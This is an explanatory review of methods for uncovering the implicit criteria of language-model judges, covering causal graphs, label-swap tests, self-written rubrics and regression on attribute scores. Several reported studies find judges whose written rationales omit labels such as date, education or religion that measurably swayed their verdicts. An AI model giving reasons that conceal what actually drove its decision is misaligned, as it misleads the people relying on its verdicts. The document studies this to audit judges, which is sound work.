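# Causal and Dependency Graphs for Recovering the Implicit Criteria of Language-Model Judges

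## What are a model's implicit criteria, and what would a causal graph of them show?

A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, can grade text as well as write it. An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted to score a text or choose the best of several. The prompt contains the material to grade and usually a list of criteria, known as a rubric. The judge's output, called a *verdict*, is a score, a class such as "safe" or "unsafe", or a choice between texts. Many judges also write a few sentences of explanation. A *reward model* also grades text, but without a rubric or an explanation. Developers train it, typically on people's choices between pairs of answers, to give a text a single number representing how much people would prefer it.

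LLM judges began as cheap substitutes for human graders but now have several uses. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), a critical review of the practice, describes judges being used to measure the quality of a model's outputs, to help train a model by scoring its answers, and to label or generate data. A verdict therefore usually has effects beyond the answer being judged. Most leaderboards, the public rankings of AI models, depend on LLM judges, and according to *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) the rankings shift as the judge models change. A judge that favours long answers will push long-winded models up such a ranking, and a developer who trains a model against that judge will get a long-winded model, even if nobody asked for length.

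*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten reasoning models as judges under several prompts and rating scales and found them broadly trustworthy in aggregate. When the judges marked answers as accurate or not, the design of the judge rarely changed how often they were right, but it did change how lenient they were. A more detailed prompt reduced leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points, so the verdicts depended on more than the answers being judged.

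### Stated criteria and implicit ones

An *attribute* is any nameable property of a text, such as clarity or length. An attribute that affects the verdict is an *implicit criterion*, whether or not the prompt or the model's explanation mentions it. Implicit criteria can overlap with the criteria in the prompt, and in an ideal judge the two sets would be the same. The criteria in a model's explanation may match neither set, because the explanation can contain plausible reasons that did not affect the verdict.

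*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well judges' scores on individual criteria explain their overall verdicts. Four judges compared pairs of answers to 500 difficult user questions. In a single reply, each judge scored the pair on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. The researchers tried to reproduce that verdict with a weighted sum of the five scores, and with a second formula that added squares and products. For GPT-4o-mini, 26% of the variation in the overall verdict remained unexplained. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, 71% was unexplained with reasoning switched on and around 90% with it off. Every judge scored conciseness, but it played no real part in the overall verdict. These models are now old, and the percentages should not be applied to current judges.

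The unexplained share includes random variation between runs and the effect of any way of combining the five scores that the formula can't express, so *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) goes too far in attributing it to factors outside the rubric. The explained share is also hard to attribute to particular criteria by regression, because the judges' scores on most pairs of supposedly separate criteria had correlations above 0.93.

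A judge that applies every criterion correctly may still have to supply its own trade-off between them. Suppose a rubric lists completeness and concision, and one answer wins on each. Unless the rubric also ranks or weighs the two, it doesn't determine a winner, and a judge that names one is relying on its own trade-off. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving six open-weight models only the outcome on each of five criteria, without the texts. The prompt banned weights and majority votes and required the label "underdetermined" whenever the criteria conflicted. The models still picked winners in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts. When the two answers were swapped, 577 of these choices stayed with the same answer, and all 577 favored the answer that had won more criteria, which is the majority rule the prompt had banned.

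When given an explicit rule, models with reasoning switched on almost never broke it (2 violations in 9,720 judgements). But when given real answers and a rubric that left the trade-off open, the much more recent GPT-6.1-sol still named a winner without declaring its premise in 29.8% of 400 conflicts. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls the two steps of judging *perception*, which is how a judge compares the texts on each attribute, and *prioritization*, which is how much each attribute counts.

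Conversely, a criterion can be in the prompt and hardly move the verdict. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked judges whether scientific claims overreached their evidence, and then edited the claims. Some edits changed only the style. Others changed how far the claim went, and human annotators confirmed the direction of the change. At matched settings, seven judges kept their verdict under 94.5% of the style edits but changed it under only 31.9% of the edits that should have mattered, so stability under style edits does not show that a judge responds much to the criterion it is supposed to measure.

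### An egg, two answers and four variables

Suppose a judge receives the question "How long do I boil an egg if I want a soft yolk?" and two answers. Answer A says in one line to boil the egg for six and a half minutes, then put it in cold water. Answer B takes two paragraphs and covers egg size, eggs straight from the fridge, altitude and peeling. The prompt asks for the more helpful answer, and the judge chooses B. The candidate criteria are clarity, completeness and length. A is probably clearer, but B is both longer and more complete, so a single verdict doesn't show which of those two qualities the judge favored. With several hundred pairs of answers to the same question, an investigator could begin to tell them apart.

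A *causal graph* is a set of variables joined by arrows, where each arrow stands for a direct cause. In the egg case every variable records a comparison: which answer is longer, which one the judge finds more complete, which one it finds clearer, and which one it chooses. One plausible graph has four arrows:

length → completeness
length → clarity
completeness → verdict
clarity → verdict

In this graph, extra length makes an answer look more complete and less clear, and those two impressions determine the verdict. A variable's *parents* are the variables with arrows pointing directly to it, so the verdict's parents are completeness and clarity. They are also *mediators*, because length affects the verdict only through them.

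Behind the arrows stand equations. Each variable is some function of its parents and of a disturbance term, which covers everything the graph leaves out. For the verdict this gives verdict = f(completeness, clarity, U), where U might include the order in which the answers appear. If the disturbances are independent of each other and the arrows never form a loop, the joint probability of the four variables splits into simple factors:

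P(length, completeness, clarity, verdict) = P(length) × P(completeness | length) × P(clarity | length) × P(verdict | completeness, clarity)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Markov Condition* derives the general rule that each variable's factor is conditioned only on its parents. The factor for the verdict omits length because completeness and clarity *screen off* length from the verdict, meaning that once we know how the judge compared the answers on those two criteria, knowing which is longer does not help predict the verdict. This makes the graph testable on ordinary data. If length still improves the prediction once completeness and clarity are included, the graph is missing something.

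The egg graph also shows why a simple correlation can mislead. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) audited 21 judges and found that the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge, whereas studies from 2023 had reported a strong preference for longer answers. Current judges may ignore length, but the egg graph would produce the same near-zero correlation if longer answers gained about as much from being more complete as they lost from being less clear. Length would then decide many individual verdicts, but these effects would cancel out in the average.

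### Watching verdicts and changing texts

In a made-up example that leaves out clarity, the longer answer is also the more complete one in 75% of pairs, and the judge picks the more complete answer 80% of the time, whatever its length. The longer answer then wins 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65% of the time. Length therefore predicts the verdict, but this win rate doesn't show whether length causes it.

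Two graphs fit these numbers. In the first, completeness affects both length and the verdict (length ← completeness → verdict), because writers who cover more ground need more words and the judge rewards the coverage. Completeness is a *confounder* here, a common cause that makes length and the verdict move together although neither affects the other. In the second, length affects the verdict through completeness (length → completeness → verdict), because the judge takes length as a sign of completeness. In both graphs, length and the verdict are independent once completeness is known, so observing the judge can't distinguish the two graphs. A *dependency graph* links variables that remain statistically related given all the others, without showing cause. It is the same in both cases, with undirected links between length and completeness and between completeness and the verdict.

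An *intervention* does tell them apart. Suppose the shorter answer in each pair is padded with repetition until it is the longer one. If completeness is a confounder, the answer that used to be longer still wins 65% of the time. If completeness is a mediator, the padding transfers the impression of completeness to the padded answer, and the other answer's share of wins falls to 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 35%. In the usual notation, P(verdict | length) describes verdicts among pairs that happen to have a certain length difference, and P(verdict | do(length)) describes verdicts after someone has set the length from outside. A *counterfactual* describes what would have happened in one particular pair if all the disturbances had stayed as they were, such as whether the judge would still have chosen B if B had been one line long.

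*Causal Inference in Statistics* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) illustrates confounding with ice cream sales and crime, which rise together although no one expects a ban on ice cream to reduce crime. Confounders in judging are harder to spot, and one source is the choice of texts. In RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, the correct response was never longer than the wrong one, a rule meant to keep length from giving away the right answer. Chen and colleagues found that this reversed the problem, since always choosing the shorter response is right on 59.7% of the pairs. On such data, a judge could appear to penalise length when it was only recognising good answers.

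Another confounder may arise within the judge. Human graders show a halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises the marks on every separate criterion, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites related effects in LLM judges as a reason to have them score one criterion at a time. Suppose the egg judge first forms a general liking for answer B and then rates B as clear, complete and better overall. A careless analyst will see these ratings agree and wrongly draw arrows from clarity and completeness to the verdict, when the general liking caused all three.

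Studying only the winning answers can also mislead an analyst. The verdict in the egg graph is a *collider*, a variable into which two arrows run. Clarity and completeness might be unrelated among all pairs, but they will usually be negatively related among the pairs that B won, because if B was not more complete, it probably won by being clearer. The analyst can therefore find a trade-off that the judge's selection created.

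The steps here assumed that the graph has no loops, that the disturbances are independent, and that padding adds only length, none of which the data could establish. Judea Pearl, who developed much of this framework, has long insisted on this point, and *Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) emphasizes the assumptions that underlie all causal inference.

### Inside the network, before the text, after the text

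*LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) compares three purposes for which researchers draw causal graphs of language models. The graphs differ in their variables and in the questions they answer.

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer the computation inside a neural network. Its variables are internal components, such as single neurons or attention heads (the units that carry information from one word to another). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes two tests of whether a component produces a behaviour. A component is necessary if the behaviour disappears when researchers remove it (*ablation*). It is sufficient if the behaviour appears when researchers copy the component's activity from a run that shows the behaviour into a run that doesn't (an *interchange intervention*).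 To test sufficiency in the egg judge, researchers could run the model once on the full pair and once with B cut to a single line, then copy one head's activity from the first run into the second and see whether the verdict returns to B. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, connects such methods to earlier work that traced gender bias through a model's layers by treating the layers as mediators. These methods produce a map of components, but researchers need to do further work to establish that any component represents a criterion such as clarity.

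Other graphs start with attributes that exist before the text does, and run attributes → text → verdict. An experienced cook, for example, writes answers that are both more complete and clearer, and those qualities shape the text the judge reads. Analysts use these graphs to study how much the verdict would change if one attribute had been different. The graph shows what else would change with that attribute and which confounders they have to hold fixed. Analysts usually assume the graph in advance, but Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, made theirs true by construction. They wrote equations for how attributes such as a job applicant's race and experience depend on each other, and had a language model turn the resulting values into text. When they change an attribute, the change passes through the equations into a new text, so they know what the correct counterfactual looks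 like.

The graphs most relevant to implicit criteria start from the finished text and run text → perceived attributes → verdict. Such a graph is itself the explanation of how the model organises what it finds in a text to reach a verdict, and no expert supplies it. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues have the judge name the attributes and rewrite texts to vary them, and an algorithm then infers the arrows. For a set of answers about food, Gemini-2-Flash named directness, practicality, completeness, clarity and understanding, while GPT-OSS-20b named relevance, depth, specificity, detail and "contextual". The researchers build a separate graph for each question, on the grounds that what makes a good answer about nutrition has little to do with what makes a good answer about programming. A graph for the boiled egg question would therefore apply only to that question.

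The arrow between "length" and "completeness" can point in opposite directions in the last two kinds of graph. Completeness causes length when a cook writes an answer, but length may cause perceived completeness when a judge reads it. Both can be true, so a graph of how texts are written can't replace a graph of how a judge reads them.

Graphs of perceived attributes assume that the text influences the verdict only through the listed attributes, which is a strong assumption. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues make it, but in their data, swapping the order of the two answers changed the verdict in over 30% of cases, and order is not an attribute of either answer. They deal with this by presenting each pair in both orders. They have no such safeguard for length, which is on none of the lists that their three models produced for food. If length still affects the verdict, a graph built from those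 lists can only show this as the effect of another attribute, such as completeness or detail.

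## Why not ask the model which criteria it used?

The easiest way to learn a judge's criteria is to read the reasons it gives for a verdict, usually called its *rationale*, or to ask it for the rubric it would use. A rationale helps only if it is *faithful*, meaning that it matches what drove the verdict and doesn't merely sound plausible. The egg judge might explain that answer B was "more thorough" when something else decided the verdict, and a reader couldn't tell from the explanation alone.

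Researchers can test whether a judge's rationale reports the criteria it used by adding a *cue*, a piece of information that should not affect the verdict. They leave both answers unchanged, attach a label to each (such as a note that an expert wrote it), then swap the labels. If the verdict changes, the labels caused the change, and a faithful rationale should mention them.

### Labels that change the verdict

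*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) ran this test on GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash with 100 pairs of answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" and 100 pairs of short stories. When labels dated the first answer to 2025 and the second to 1950, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time. With the dates swapped, it chose the first 42% of the time. Neither model mentioned a label in any rationale, and both cited qualities such as clarity, fluency or completeness instead.

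*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that used six judges and six kinds of label: the source of the text, its date, and the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table gives the results for two of these labels on the short stories. The swing is how many percentage points more often the judge chose the first story when it had the favored label than when the labels were swapped.

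| Judge | Swing toward "2025" over "1950" | Rationales mentioning the date | Swing toward "educated" author | Rationales mentioning education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama3-70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

Gemma-3-27B also favored stories with a "human" label over those with a "language model" label by 45 points, but mentioned the source in 1.5% of its rationales. Gender labels moved no judge by more than 6 points, which could be chance with 100 pairs per condition.

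Judges mentioned the labels more often on the factual questions, in 10% of rationales on average against 2% for the stories. Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's education in 76% of its rationales there. But a mention is not good evidence of influence either. On the same questions, Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of rationales and Gemma-3-27B in 25%, while their swings were 3 points and zero. (Changes in opposite directions cancel out in this measure, so a zero swing can hide some changed verdicts.)

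Some of these labels may be relevant. A science answer from 1950 may well be out of date, so a judge can reasonably mark it down for that, but the date should still appear in its rationale. The prompt may also have made faithful rationales less likely, because it asked for the choice before the reason. A language model writes its output in order, so the reason could not have affected the choice. None of these six judges is a current model.

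*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) tested seven somewhat newer models that wrote out their reasoning on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. The study changed the applications themselves, which gives less control than changing a label. Over 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision flipped, it cited religion in only 12.4% of responses. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, it called the same debt-to-income ratio insurmountable in one and outweighed by good credit in the other. These effects are much smaller than those of the labels, but an auditor who read only the reasoning would have missed most of them.

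### Cue invariance as a causal test

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, call a judge *cue-invariant* if changing the cue while the texts stay fixed changes neither the verdict nor measurable features of the explanation. For the verdict, the condition is:

P(verdict | texts, do(cue)) = P(verdict | texts)

The investigator decides which text gets which label, so no property of the texts can confound the result. The test checks whether a causal graph of the judge needs an arrow from cue to verdict. A judge that fails depends on something it should ignore. Passing shows much less, because even a judge that called every comparison a tie would pass. Tapwal and colleagues describe invariance as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation.

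The judges were five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, very small by current standards. Most of the tests used two paraphrases of a summary by the same language model, so the two differed little in quality. Of 100 such pairs, one human annotator called 94 ties and another called 92 ties. The judges saw the pairs under four conditions: without labels, with one summary labeled as the work of a language model and the other as the work of older software, with those labels swapped, and with uninformative badges.

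Without labels, the judges split roughly evenly between the two summaries. When summary 1 was labeled "language model", three of the five judges chose it in all 1,000 comparisons, and the other two chose it 860 and 750 times. With the labels swapped, the five judges still chose summary 1 between 750 and 1,000 times, although a judge that followed the label should have switched to summary 2. The paper describes this result as anchoring on a misleading label in one place and as resistance to it in another. When the two summaries were identical and only the labels differed, the judges called a tie at least 976 times in 1,000. The experiment therefore shows that adding labels can change a verdict, but not that these judges prefer texts by language models.

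Tapwal and colleagues measured whether the wording of each explanation was closer to a description of the favored label than to one of the other label, not how often explanations mentioned a label. They used only cases where the verdict had stayed the same. The wording was closer to the favored label's description in about 43% of Mistral-7B's explanations, 25% to 35% of Llama-3.1-8B's, and 10% or fewer of the other three judges'. These measures are rough, and the paper gives no confidence intervals.

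The numbering of the rubric's levels is a cleaner cue, because the rubric defines what each number means and the numbers carry no information about quality on their own. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbers, kept the description of each level, and converted the resulting scores back to the original scale. Across 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, a judge's agreement with its original scores was never higher after the reversal than after a plain rerun, and the reversal affected every judge to some degree.

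### Writing the evidence first

If judges decide first and explain afterwards, an obvious remedy is to reverse the order. Tapwal and colleagues propose a procedure for this called Proof-Before-Preference. Before giving any verdict, the judge writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the passages that support each note. It cannot revise these notes afterwards. It then scores each criterion from 0 to 5 using only the notes, and the scores, normally weighted equally, determine the verdict.

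Under this procedure, adding labels of any kind changed the number of ties by at most 14 in 1,000. In another test, judges decided under swapped labels and then saw the correct ones. With the ordinary prompt, they changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts after the reveal, compared with 5% to 22% under Proof-Before-Preference. Models often revise an answer when asked again, so some of these changes may have been unrelated to the labels. Padding one summary with redundant text raised the share of verdicts favoring it by 4 to 11 points with the ordinary prompt and by at most 2 points with locked notes.

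A prompt that listed the same four criteria but did not lock any notes did worse than the ordinary prompt, with a rise of 9 to 14 points for the padded summary.

Much of the stability comes from ties, though. Judges with locked notes called 82% to 94% of the unlabelled pairs ties, while judges with the ordinary prompt never did. A tie is the right answer for near-identical summaries, but the result would be more convincing with evidence that the procedure still identifies the better summary when there is one. The procedure also does little to reveal a judge's implicit criteria, because it gives the judge four criteria with fixed weights, so only how the judge reads each text is its own.

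### Asking for a rubric

The other option is to have the model state its criteria before it sees the texts it will grade. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) presents GER-Eval, a framework that separates writing a rubric from applying it. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, wrote rubrics for dialogue, answers to user instructions, news summaries and biomedical summaries. The rubrics mostly had five to eight criteria. They looked sensible, and in most cases more than half of the criteria matched ones that people had written for the same task.

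Each model then scored texts with its own rubric twice, once with the rubric alone and once with scored examples added. A model that can reliably apply its criteria should give similar scores both times. GPT-4o did so on dialogue, where 86% of its scores agreed and the correlation was 0.89. GPT-4o-mini's scores on biomedical summaries agreed 41% of the time, with a correlation of 0.25. Agreement on news summaries ranged from 53% to 72%.

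Siro and colleagues conclude that models apply their own rubrics consistently, with correlations above 0.8 in most cases, but their results show correlations that high for only 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, and for none on biomedical summaries. They also conclude that models interpret their own rubrics better than human ones, but on dialogue the correlations were lower with the models' own rubrics (0.57 to 0.89) than with the human rubric (0.89 to 0.95).

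The researchers also gave all five models the same rubric, written by either Llama or GPT-4o, and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and values near 0 mean almost none. With Llama's dialogue rubric, agreement was between 0.73 and 0.81 on every criterion. On biomedical summaries, it was below 0.2 on every criterion of both rubrics, including "accuracy", so the models were scoring different things under the same word and definition. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, cites this work as showing that models disagree when they apply the same model-written rubric, which is fair for the biomedical summaries but not for dialogue.

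Self-written rubrics also leave out criteria. *RubricBench* (2026) compared them with rubrics written by human annotators and found that 17.9% of the models' criteria were of low necessity, against 10.1% of the human ones. The best automatic method recovered only 53.8% of the human criteria, even though it started from high-level criteria that people had chosen. In one case, the human rubric required the answer to say that the task was infeasible, while the model's rubric checked for particular software libraries. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) reports that the main weakness is selection, because models often generate a needed criterion but leave it out of the final list.

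Even a complete rubric, applied consistently, would not show how the model judges without one. GER-Eval doesn't test judging without a rubric, and there is reason to doubt that the model would use the same criteria, since in the study by Feuer and colleagues, a judge's overall verdict often differed from the scores it had given in the same reply.

### What models can report about their own criteria

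Some self-reports are informative. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters, each with random weights on five attributes. For example, one character might choose between condos and care a lot about ceiling height. The training data included examples of choices but not the weights. The researchers then used each model's later choices to estimate the weights it had learned, and separately asked it how heavily it weighed each attribute.

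The reported and estimated weights had a correlation of 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The same models without this training produced correlations near zero, so common sense does not explain the result. After further training on examples of accurate reports, the correlations rose to about 0.75. Squaring these figures shows that the reports accounted for a little over a quarter of the variation at first and slightly more than half after the extra training. The reports are therefore far better than guesses but still too inaccurate to replace measuring the weights.

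*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that the training may have stored a fact about the character's preferences, which the model later retrieves without monitoring its own decision. That may not matter much to someone who only wants the right weights. It matters more for an ordinary judge, whose stored description of itself may come from what people have written about good grading. The condo task is also easier than judging prose, because the model is given the attributes and doesn't have to identify them in a text.

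Written criteria can improve a judge's verdicts even if they don't explain them. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that judges were better at telling good responses from bad ones when they had human-written rubrics for the specific question than when they had general rubrics or none.

Rationales are also a good source of hypotheses, and some methods for building causal graphs start from attributes that the judge names. Arcuschin and colleagues list every factor that at least one of their seven models used silently. Excluding the combinations of factor and model with silent use, the model cited the factor in its reasoning in 83% of combinations. Rationales from several judges can therefore reveal criteria that one judge's rationales omit. In the hiring task, six models cited an applicant's ability to speak Spanish, while the seventh, QwQ-32B, rarely cited it but favored Spanish speakers by 4 percentage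 points.

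## What do regression weights on attribute scores reveal?

Plunkett and colleagues could check their models' reports because they had also estimated the weights from the models' choices. An investigator can do the same for any judge. A language model scores many texts, or pairs of texts, on a list of attributes, and a regression finds the weighted sum of those scores that best predicts the judge's verdicts. The weights describe what the judge seems to reward, without relying on the judge's own explanations.

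### What one weight means

In JudgeProfile, Cao and colleagues model the choice between answers A and B with a logistic regression:

P(judge picks A) ≈ σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Each d records whether A or B has more of one attribute, with +1 for A, −1 for B, and 0 for no clear direction. Each w is that attribute's weight, and b covers any general leaning toward A. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the sum into a probability, with σ(0) = 50%.

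The judge Gemma-4-31B has a weight of 0.52 on instruction adherence. Suppose the other terms in the sum cancel out, so that A would win half the time. If A follows the instructions better, the sum becomes 0.52 and A's chance of winning rises to 63%, whereas it falls to 37% if B follows them better. The judge also has weights of 0.41 on the quality of an answer's strategy and 0.33 on the correctness of its final answer. If A follows the instructions better but loses on both of these, the sum is 0.52 − 0.41 − 0.33 = −0.22, and A wins about 45% of the time.

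A weight is therefore based on comparing pairs that have the same readings on the other 86 attributes. It doesn't measure the effect of editing answer A to follow the instructions better, because the edit might change other things too.

### Twenty-one judges and 87 attributes

Cao and colleagues collected 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets and ran 21 judges on them. The judges had between 0.8 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters. Each judge compared the two answers in every pair on 87 attributes, ranging from factual accuracy to humor. Each attribute had its own call, repeated with the answers in the opposite order, for a total of 182.7 million calls across all judges. A comparison counted only if the judge favored the same answer in both orders, and was otherwise scored as zero.

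When two judges picked different winners, they still agreed on which answer had more of a given attribute in 85.9% of the comparisons that counted. This figure covers 19 judges and excludes the two smallest because they chose whichever answer appeared second about 80% of the time. In one case, eight judges preferred one home workout plan and 11 preferred the other. All 19 rated the second plan more specific, and all 18 with a consistent reading rated the first more insightful. Cao and colleagues conclude that judges often agree on the qualities of two answers but weight them differently.

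That conclusion depends heavily on the filter. When judges picked different winners, only 22% of their attribute comparisons passed it. With a single reading from each judge, the agreement falls from 85.9% to 69.5%, where guessing would give 50%. The judges gave their overall verdicts only once, so a fair comparison should use single readings for both. The advantage for attributes then disappears, since across all pairs the judges agreed on 76.7% of verdicts and 76.5% of attribute readings.

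Agreement was also lowest on the attributes that mattered most. When judges picked different winners, their agreement averaged 87.1% on the quarter of attributes with the smallest weights and 76.8% on the quarter with the largest. Agreement was 92.5% on verbosity but 64.2% on factual accuracy, so some of these splits probably come from judges disagreeing about which answer is correct.

The evidence that judges have different priorities is stronger. Weights fitted on separate halves of each judge's data agreed closely, with a corrected reliability between 0.911 and 0.986, but the mean correlation between different judges' weights was only 0.609. In a simulation where every judge had the same true weights, estimation noise lowered that correlation only to 0.944, so noise can't explain most of the difference. Differences in perception can't either, because the mean correlation was still just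 0.575 when every judge's verdicts were regressed on the majority reading for each attribute. Gemma-3-27B weighted empathy more than correctness, and Mistral-Small-24B weighted formatting above any other attribute.

Reliable weights can still be wrong, because a systematic error will appear in both halves of the data. Some weights also depend heavily on whose readings go into the regression. The average weight on harmfulness, in multiples of a judge's typical weight, was −5.71 with each judge's own readings and −2.54 with the majority readings. Quite different weights can also predict verdicts almost equally well, so good prediction is weak evidence that a particular set of weights is right. A judge's own weights reproduced 82.2% of its verdicts on average, and replacing them with the weights of one other judge, Qwen3.5-27B, lowered the figure only to 79.9%.

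The high reliability also requires pooling all 17 datasets. Within individual datasets, the average correlation between halves ranged from 0.19 to 0.78, so the weights for one kind of task are much less certain than the overall weights.

Cao and colleagues also used weights to change verdicts. They kept each judge's attribute readings and fitted new weights to each dataset's reference labels, which came from human preferences, AI preferences or benchmark answers. Average agreement with the labels on held-out pairs rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. Evidently, the judges' readings could predict the labels better than their own verdicts did. Part of the gain comes from fitting patterns specific to each dataset. For example, choosing the more verbose answer matches the label 79% of the time in Nectar but 27% of the time in PPE Best-of-K. Without RM-Bench, where differences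 in style largely reveal the label, the average gain is 3.99 points instead of 5.49.

The researchers also tested a prompt that listed the six attributes with the largest target weights as a rubric. Qwen3.5-4B's agreement with the labels rose by 3 points, but its fitted weights moved slightly further from the target weights, so naming a criterion in a rubric evidently doesn't control how much weight the model gives it.

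### Finding attributes that nobody listed

JudgeProfile starts from a fixed list of criteria, so it can't assign a weight to any criterion outside that list. Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart (2025), in *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences*, have a language model draw up the list instead. They give Gemini-1.5-Pro batches of questions on similar topics or tasks, with the chosen and rejected answers, and ask what might explain the choices. The model then merges duplicates such as "relevancy" and "relevance to user query", defines each attribute, and marks which answer in each pair better fits each definition.

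The analysis covered eight domains: five groups of Reddit forums (general questions, travel, food, law, and book and film recommendations), software questions, a safety dataset and a general dataset of AI preferences. Attributes that appeared in at least half of the domains, such as clarity, count as shared. Others are specific to particular domains, such as "recipe modification" for food.

The regression, which they call *hierarchical multi-domain regression*, splits each weight into two parts:

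weight in domain d = shared weight + deviation for domain d

If clarity has a shared weight of 0.3 and a deviation of −0.1 for food, its weight in food is 0.2. When two answers are otherwise evenly matched, this weight raises the clearer one's chance of winning from 50% to about 55%. The fitting procedure penalizes large weights, which pushes many to zero. It also requires the shared weights to predict verdicts reasonably well by themselves, so they can be used in a new domain.

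Calderon and colleagues fitted this model to 12 sources of preferences: human choices, two reward models, and nine LLM judges, some of which used the same model with different prompts. It predicted 78% to 85% of the LLM judges' verdicts, about 70% of the reward models' and 65.5% of the human choices. A simpler model with only weights shared across domains was 3.2 percentage points less accurate on the human choices but only about half a point less accurate, on average, on the LLM judges. The LLM judges' priorities apparently varied less across domains than people's did, at least in ways a weighted sum can represent.

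Accuracy and factuality were among the most important attributes for GPT-4o but had no weight for the human choices, which favored clarity, authority and confidence. Most of the human choices were votes on Reddit and Stack Overflow, and the researchers suggest that non-expert readers can't easily check the facts, so they reward answers that sound expert.

The researchers tested whether the weights identify attributes that matter to a judge. They took the four attributes with the largest weights for that judge in each domain and told another model to consider them when answering 400 new questions. The judge then compared these answers with answers written without the advice. As a control, they repeated the procedure with four random attributes from the same domain. The table shows how often the advised answers won, with a tie counting as half a win.

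| Judge | Model writing the answers | Top four attributes | Four random attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | GPT-4o-mini | 85.9% | 65.1% |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | Gemini-1.5-Flash | 63.4% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | 68.7% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | Gemini-1.5-Flash | 57.4% | 45.8% |
| QRM (a reward model) | GPT-4o-mini | 55.1% | 44.1% |
| QRM (a reward model) | Gemini-1.5-Flash | 50.1% | 36.0% |

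The top four attributes beat the random four every time, by 10 to 21 points. This is better evidence than a good fit, because the researchers changed the answers and saw the verdicts change. But the advice changed four attributes at once, along with anything else the writing model did to follow it. A model told to show "depth of knowledge" may write a more complete answer, and the judge may be rewarding that. The test supports the four attributes together but can't confirm any one weight.

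In their second test, the researchers used the weights to settle cases where a judge changed its verdict when the answers swapped places, which happened in 11% to 32% of pairs. They asked a model which answer did better on four chosen attributes and checked whether the result matched the human choice. Attributes that counted more for people than for the judge worked best in nine of ten combinations, with gains of 4 to 11 points over leaving the tie unresolved, compared with 2 to 5 points for random attributes. Because the target was the human choice, this test is better evidence about the human weights than about the judge's.

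Even an automatic list of this kind is limited to the attributes a language model suggests. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, find the attributes before anyone has named them. They convert each answer in a pair to an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one embedding from the other. They then train a *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network that learns to rebuild this difference from a few active features. Theirs has 32 features, of which about four are active for any pair. The network can rebuild thousands of differences from so few features only if they capture common ways that two answers differ.

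The researchers use a language model only at this point, to describe what five pairs with a strongly active feature have in common. A second model uses the description to label other pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if those labels don't match its activity. In seven preference datasets, this method found attributes that few people would have listed. In one dataset, an emphasis on sustainable and eco-friendly options lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points.

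*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) applied the method to verdicts by GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on 27,734 pairs. All three judges favored answers built on concrete structures and measurable processes over answers that embraced flexibility and uncertainty, whereas human raters tended to prefer the latter. On legal questions from Reddit, GPT-5.1 strongly disfavored replies that pointed to outside resources, while Reddit users tended to rate such replies highly.

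However, the features that people can understand leave out much of what predicts the verdicts. Of the 32 features, 18 had descriptions that passed the check. The full set predicted the verdicts with a score of 0.61 to 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Features from a network trained directly on the judges' verdicts scored 0.81 to 0.84, but at most six of those 32 had usable descriptions. Wedgwood and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that the verdicts depend nonlinearly on the embeddings. The second network also received the question as input, which could explain some of its advantage.

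### Why two studies disagree about the fit

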